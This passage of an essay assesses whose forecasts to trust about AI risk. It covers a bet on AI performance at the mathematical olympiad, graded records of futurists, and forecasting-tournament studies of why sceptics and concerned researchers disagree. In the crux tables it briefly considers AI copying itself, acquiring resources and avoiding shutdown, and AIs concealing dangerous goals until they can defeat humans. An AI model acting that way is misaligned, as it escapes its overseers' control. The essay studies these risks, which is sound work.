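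Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal itself showed little new ability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, in which 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The models solved five problems rated between 5 and 25 and failed the one rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many easier problems. Google had already reported in May 2025 that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialised system AlphaProof solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Epoch thinks the real advance was in reliability, because the models had a single attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

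Epoch's argument doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's win, because the bet compares July 2025 with 2021. Epoch compares it with the previous few months, by which time most of the surprise had already happened. But Epoch's argument shows how much the result depended on luck. A slightly harder set of problems might have left the models without a gold medal, and Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit even though AI's ability was the same.

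The bet also shows that rival theories of AI rarely disagree about anything that can be checked soon. Yudkowsky had named several things that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first.

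### Graded futurists

Two projects provide a useful larger sample by grading old predictions about technology. Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked predictions of theirs that were old enough to judge. He found that all of the futurists had done badly, so he added a few people he remembered as having done well.

| Forecaster | Share correct | What Luu thinks they relied on |
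|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Great faith in quantum physics, computers and biotechnology |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author | 7% | Exponential growth continuing almost everywhere |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | 10% | Extending existing trends, with a shallow grasp of the subjects |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 50% | Detailed knowledge of the software industry |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Betting against other people's rash claims |

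Luu concluded that people who applied one or two big ideas to everything forecast badly, whether or not the ideas were right. They also tended to know each subject only superficially and seldom examined their own mistakes. The better forecasters knew their field in detail and criticised their own records. Yegge, for example, thought Luu had graded his predictions too generously.

Kurzweil's case shows how a big idea goes wrong. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would be more than a year. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than he first forecast. In computing, he extended curves for chip performance without accounting for what produced them, at a time when, according to Luu, engineers already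 expected the easy gains to end.

That supports half of Yudkowsky's objection. Knowledge of the mechanism would have helped Kurzweil, as it helped Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft, who predicted in memos from the 1990s that the web browser would become a platform for other software. But the people in Luu's sample who understood the mechanisms were not the ones with a single grand theory. Deep knowledge is also not enough. Steve Ballmer ran Microsoft with information as good as Gates had had, and said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

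Luu's comparison is weaker than his percentages make it look. He chose the successful forecasters from memory, already knowing they had succeeded, and he warns that this could introduce several biases. He graded only nine of Yegge's predictions, mostly for the next five to ten years, while some of the futurists were looking much further ahead. Caplan's perfect score comes from his own count of 23 bets. Caplan's method can't reveal a major change until it is nearly certain, so it wouldn't help anyone foresee one.

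Kurzweil's score also depends heavily on how strictly the grader reads vague claims. His admirers often repeat a figure of 86%, which treats 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked a list of predictions that one of those admirers had cited and got 7%. Karnofsky looked at other assessments of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 and judged the record somewhere between mediocre and fine, too aggressive but with notable hits.

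Karnofsky commissioned the second project himself. He wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right, so he chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and graded them for accuracy and difficulty. Karnofsky looked only at predictions made at least 30 years ahead. On the hard ones, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35%.

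Karnofsky concluded that the three writers were neither oracles nor hopeless, and that people who put serious effort into forecasting AI should do better. The result is more favourable than Luu's, partly because nobody chose the writers for their success or failure as forecasters. But the study has no benchmark for how often a reasonable person would have been right, and Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, since he was defending his view that this could be the most important century in history. The researchers spent only about eight weeks on the work and did not record how confident the writers were. Because bold predictions and casual guesses count the same, the study can't show whether a confident theorist would have beaten an eclectic.

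### People who backed deep learning early

The best evidence for the objection may be the success of people who bet on deep learning when most experts doubted it. Yudkowsky himself named two who had made bold, correct predictions. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, predicted that deep learning would work and then that his company could master Go. Dario Amodei predicted that adding more layers to language models would keep improving them when others thought the gains would run out. Both had a view of what drives progress, and both did much better than someone averaging expert opinion would have.

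Survivorship bias makes this question hard to answer. Suppose that 50 people are each certain of a different route to AI, and one route works. The person who chose it will look prescient even if all 50 were guessing, and the other 49 will be forgotten. Yudkowsky's 2001 programme was one of the routes that didn't work. It included a new programming language, Flare, which was documented as able to solve problems no other language realistically could. People who failed had confidence and detailed theories too, so neither can distinguish the winners.

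Backers also differ from ordinary forecasters because they work to make their predictions true. When Hassabis said that DeepMind could master Go, he was describing a project he would direct. That required good judgment about what was possible, but predicting what strangers will do with a technology is a different skill.

Some early work on neural networks was eclectic. Under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, one commenter defended researchers who noticed that the brain does powerful computation with neurons, built simple versions, and tried them on various problems. These researchers had a loose analogy and a willingness to experiment but no theory of intelligence, which Yudkowsky regarded as a poor basis for expecting success.

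Counting only the forecasts that people made after they attracted attention corrects for survivorship. Luu defends his choice of Yegge on the ground that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. For the same reason, Hassabis's forecast about Go counts for more than his original bet. Amodei's later forecasts are mixed, but his record on AI is still better than most people's, and it supports his view of what drives progress more than the dates he predicted.

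## Does accuracy on short-run AI questions show whom to trust about catastrophe?

It hasn't so far. In the 2022 tournament that compared superforecasters with experts, the most accurate short-run forecasters were about as worried about 2100 as the least accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

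### What a correlation near zero can show

A strong link would probably have shown up in this result, because with 169 participants chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond about 0.15 in either direction. A moderate link could have gone undetected, because a few dozen questions measure skill badly. If a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as only 0.15.

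The 38 questions also covered carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, and someone's accuracy about the price of hydrogen is weak evidence of their judgment about AI. On the four AI outcomes alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and they were also more worried. The median expert had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, against 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

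But someone who expected AI to cure most diseases by 2035 would have scored as well on those four outcomes as someone who expected it to kill everyone. Trusting people about catastrophe because they predicted benchmark scores well means assuming that whatever made them right about the speed of progress also makes them right about how very capable AIs will behave. No resolved question in the tournament tests that assumption.

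### An eight-week attempt to settle the dispute

The institute had already tried a more direct approach. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, describes the project. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. The organisers recruited them largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

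Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate began at 0.10% and the concerned group's at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, online debate and moderated video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The two groups' estimates still did not overlap, as the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

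Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and hour-long forecasts on four. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used the answers to calculate how far each question would move a participant on average, and how far it would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant.

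The best crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI can copy itself without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the middle pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, by about one point on average, or roughly 5%.

The pair's estimates would move closer only if METR did not find these abilities, in which case the concerned participant's would fall from 22.9% to 19.4%. If METR did find them, the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's only from 0.20% to 0.22%, widening the gap. Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, though that is an increase of only 0.9 percentage points.

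Some of this stubbornness follows from the rules of probability. A consistent person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to their estimate ever reaching 1%. More generally, sceptics must think that any event that would greatly raise their estimate is unlikely.

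### Where the disagreement came from

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither ignorance of the other side's arguments nor different expectations for the 2020s explained most of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Both groups could summarise their opponents' case accurately. They also gave similar odds that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group.

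The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The two groups were much closer when asked for the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being. The median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

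Rosenberg and colleagues found that a disagreement about evidence lay behind these forecasts. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that smarter species have often driven others extinct. This resembles the contrast between an outside view and an inside view, though the project didn't measure how many frameworks anyone used.

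Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their p(doom) by 2030. The median sceptic would not change their estimate if that happened. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

The sample was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the lack of movement may not be typical. Participants were also poor judges of what would change their estimates. The concerned ones had generally expected new AI policies to have little effect, yet policy attention was the main reason they gave for changing their estimates. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two successive AI disasters, the second much larger, would raise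 their estimate to 37%. After an hour, the figure was 17%, lower than their starting estimate.

### Why the next few years separate the groups so poorly

An event can help a reader choose between two frameworks only if the frameworks imply different probabilities for it. By Bayes' theorem, the reader multiplies their prior odds on one framework over the other by the ratio of the probabilities the frameworks imply for the outcome. If both imply a 60% chance of the event, the ratio is 1 whether or not it happens, so the odds stay the same, even after a hundred such events.

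The table applies this to a reader who starts out trusting each group equally. The forecasts in the first row are invented, and the rest are the groups' medians from the 2023 project.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Trust in the concerned group if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event on which they agree | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without a bug | 65% | 70% | 48% | 54% |
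| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% |

If the reader also adopts each group's final estimate of catastrophe, 20% or 0.12%, their estimate starts at about 10%. The coding result would move it to 9.7% or 10.8%, depending on the outcome. A positive finding from METR would raise it to about 19%, and a negative one would lower it to about 8.7%. Most short-run AI questions, including benchmark scores, are closer to the coding question than to the METR one.

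Someone who expects AIs to behave well until they are strong enough to defeat humans will make the same forecasts for the years before that point as someone who expects them to behave well forever. Their forecasting records therefore can't show which of them is right about extinction.

### What the participants said would move them

The participants' lists are the best guide to which events to watch. The last two columns give each group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the event happens.

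| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
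| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities above | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous unsolved mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

By December 2026, the question in the last row had the clearest answer. The list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

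The event was spectacular, but participants had rated it almost useless as a crux. It would have raised the median sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to 0.12% and left the median concerned participant slightly less worried than if it hadn't happened.

It also counts slightly in favour of the sceptics as forecasters, since they had given it twice the probability that the concerned group had. That is one bit of evidence, as much as Yudkowsky gained over Christiano in the Olympiad bet. It would be a mistake to apply that factor of two directly to the question of catastrophe. Doing so would cut a reader's trust in the concerned group from 50% to 33%, and their estimate of catastrophe from 10% to about 7%. But the forecasts were ten-minute guesses, both groups thought the event unlikely, and nothing in the sceptics' reasons for doubting extinction implies that AI will be good at mathematics.

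Rosenberg and colleagues expected most of their questions to resolve in 2030. A question about whether something will happen by then can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Scoring the groups before 2030 would therefore reward whoever gave higher probabilities, which on most of these questions was the concerned group. The METR question will also need careful judging, because it requires all three abilities under real or closely simulated conditions.

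The tournament's next large batch of questions also resolves in 2030. The results should show whether people who were accurate over three years stay accurate over eight, which would be more direct evidence about whom to trust on long-range forecasts than anything available now. As Rosenberg and colleagues say, it would still be unclear how much a good record on 2030 questions should count toward trusting someone's forecasts for 2100.

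### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to other people either by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, or by calculating from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. They think human extinction by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasts of it rest on personal judgment, and putting a number on that judgment makes speculation look like measurement.

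They add that a good forecasting record doesn't make the numbers reliable, because nobody can measure skill on events this rare. The arithmetic supports them. If the true chance of some type of event is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% adds only about 0.00008 to their expected Brier score, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Seeing a hundred such events fail to happen would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, since that outcome has a 90% chance if the true figure is 0.1% and a 37% chance if it is 1%.

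In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), the podcaster Liron Shapira accused Kapoor and Narayanan of misunderstanding Bayesian probability. To a Bayesian, a probability expresses how confident someone is given what they know, so it needs no reference class. That is a fair point about what the numbers mean, but it doesn't show that a government should rely on them, since a coherent probability can still be wildly wrong.

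Other critics defend the numbers as a way to hold forecasters to account, since stated probabilities let everyone see who is usually right. This is a good reason to want probabilities for next year's events but, as explained above, a much weaker reason to want them for extinction.

The best objection is that if nobody can show that the risk is high, nobody can show that it is low enough to make restrictions on AI unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that governments choose policies that do good across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. Critics asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk were large.

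Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives a partial answer. They again reject cost-benefit calculations built on such probabilities, and recommend making society more resilient, which helps against many dangers at once. They also argue that restricting powerful models to a few organisations could increase risk by creating single points of failure. This will not satisfy someone who expects a superintelligence to defeat any society, however resilient. The recommendations depend on the essay's view of how powerful AI can become, so the disagreement about frameworks leads to disagreement about policy.

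A policymaker may not need a precise probability of catastrophe, only to know whether it is high enough to justify a particular measure. Suppose a measure would remove the whole risk and the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as costly as the measure. The measure is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, so the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% both justify it. If the measure would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1%, which falls between the two estimates, so the two groups give opposite advice.

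Several sceptics in the 2023 project had reached a similar view without the arithmetic. One called a 1% risk high. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, since both were "too damn high".
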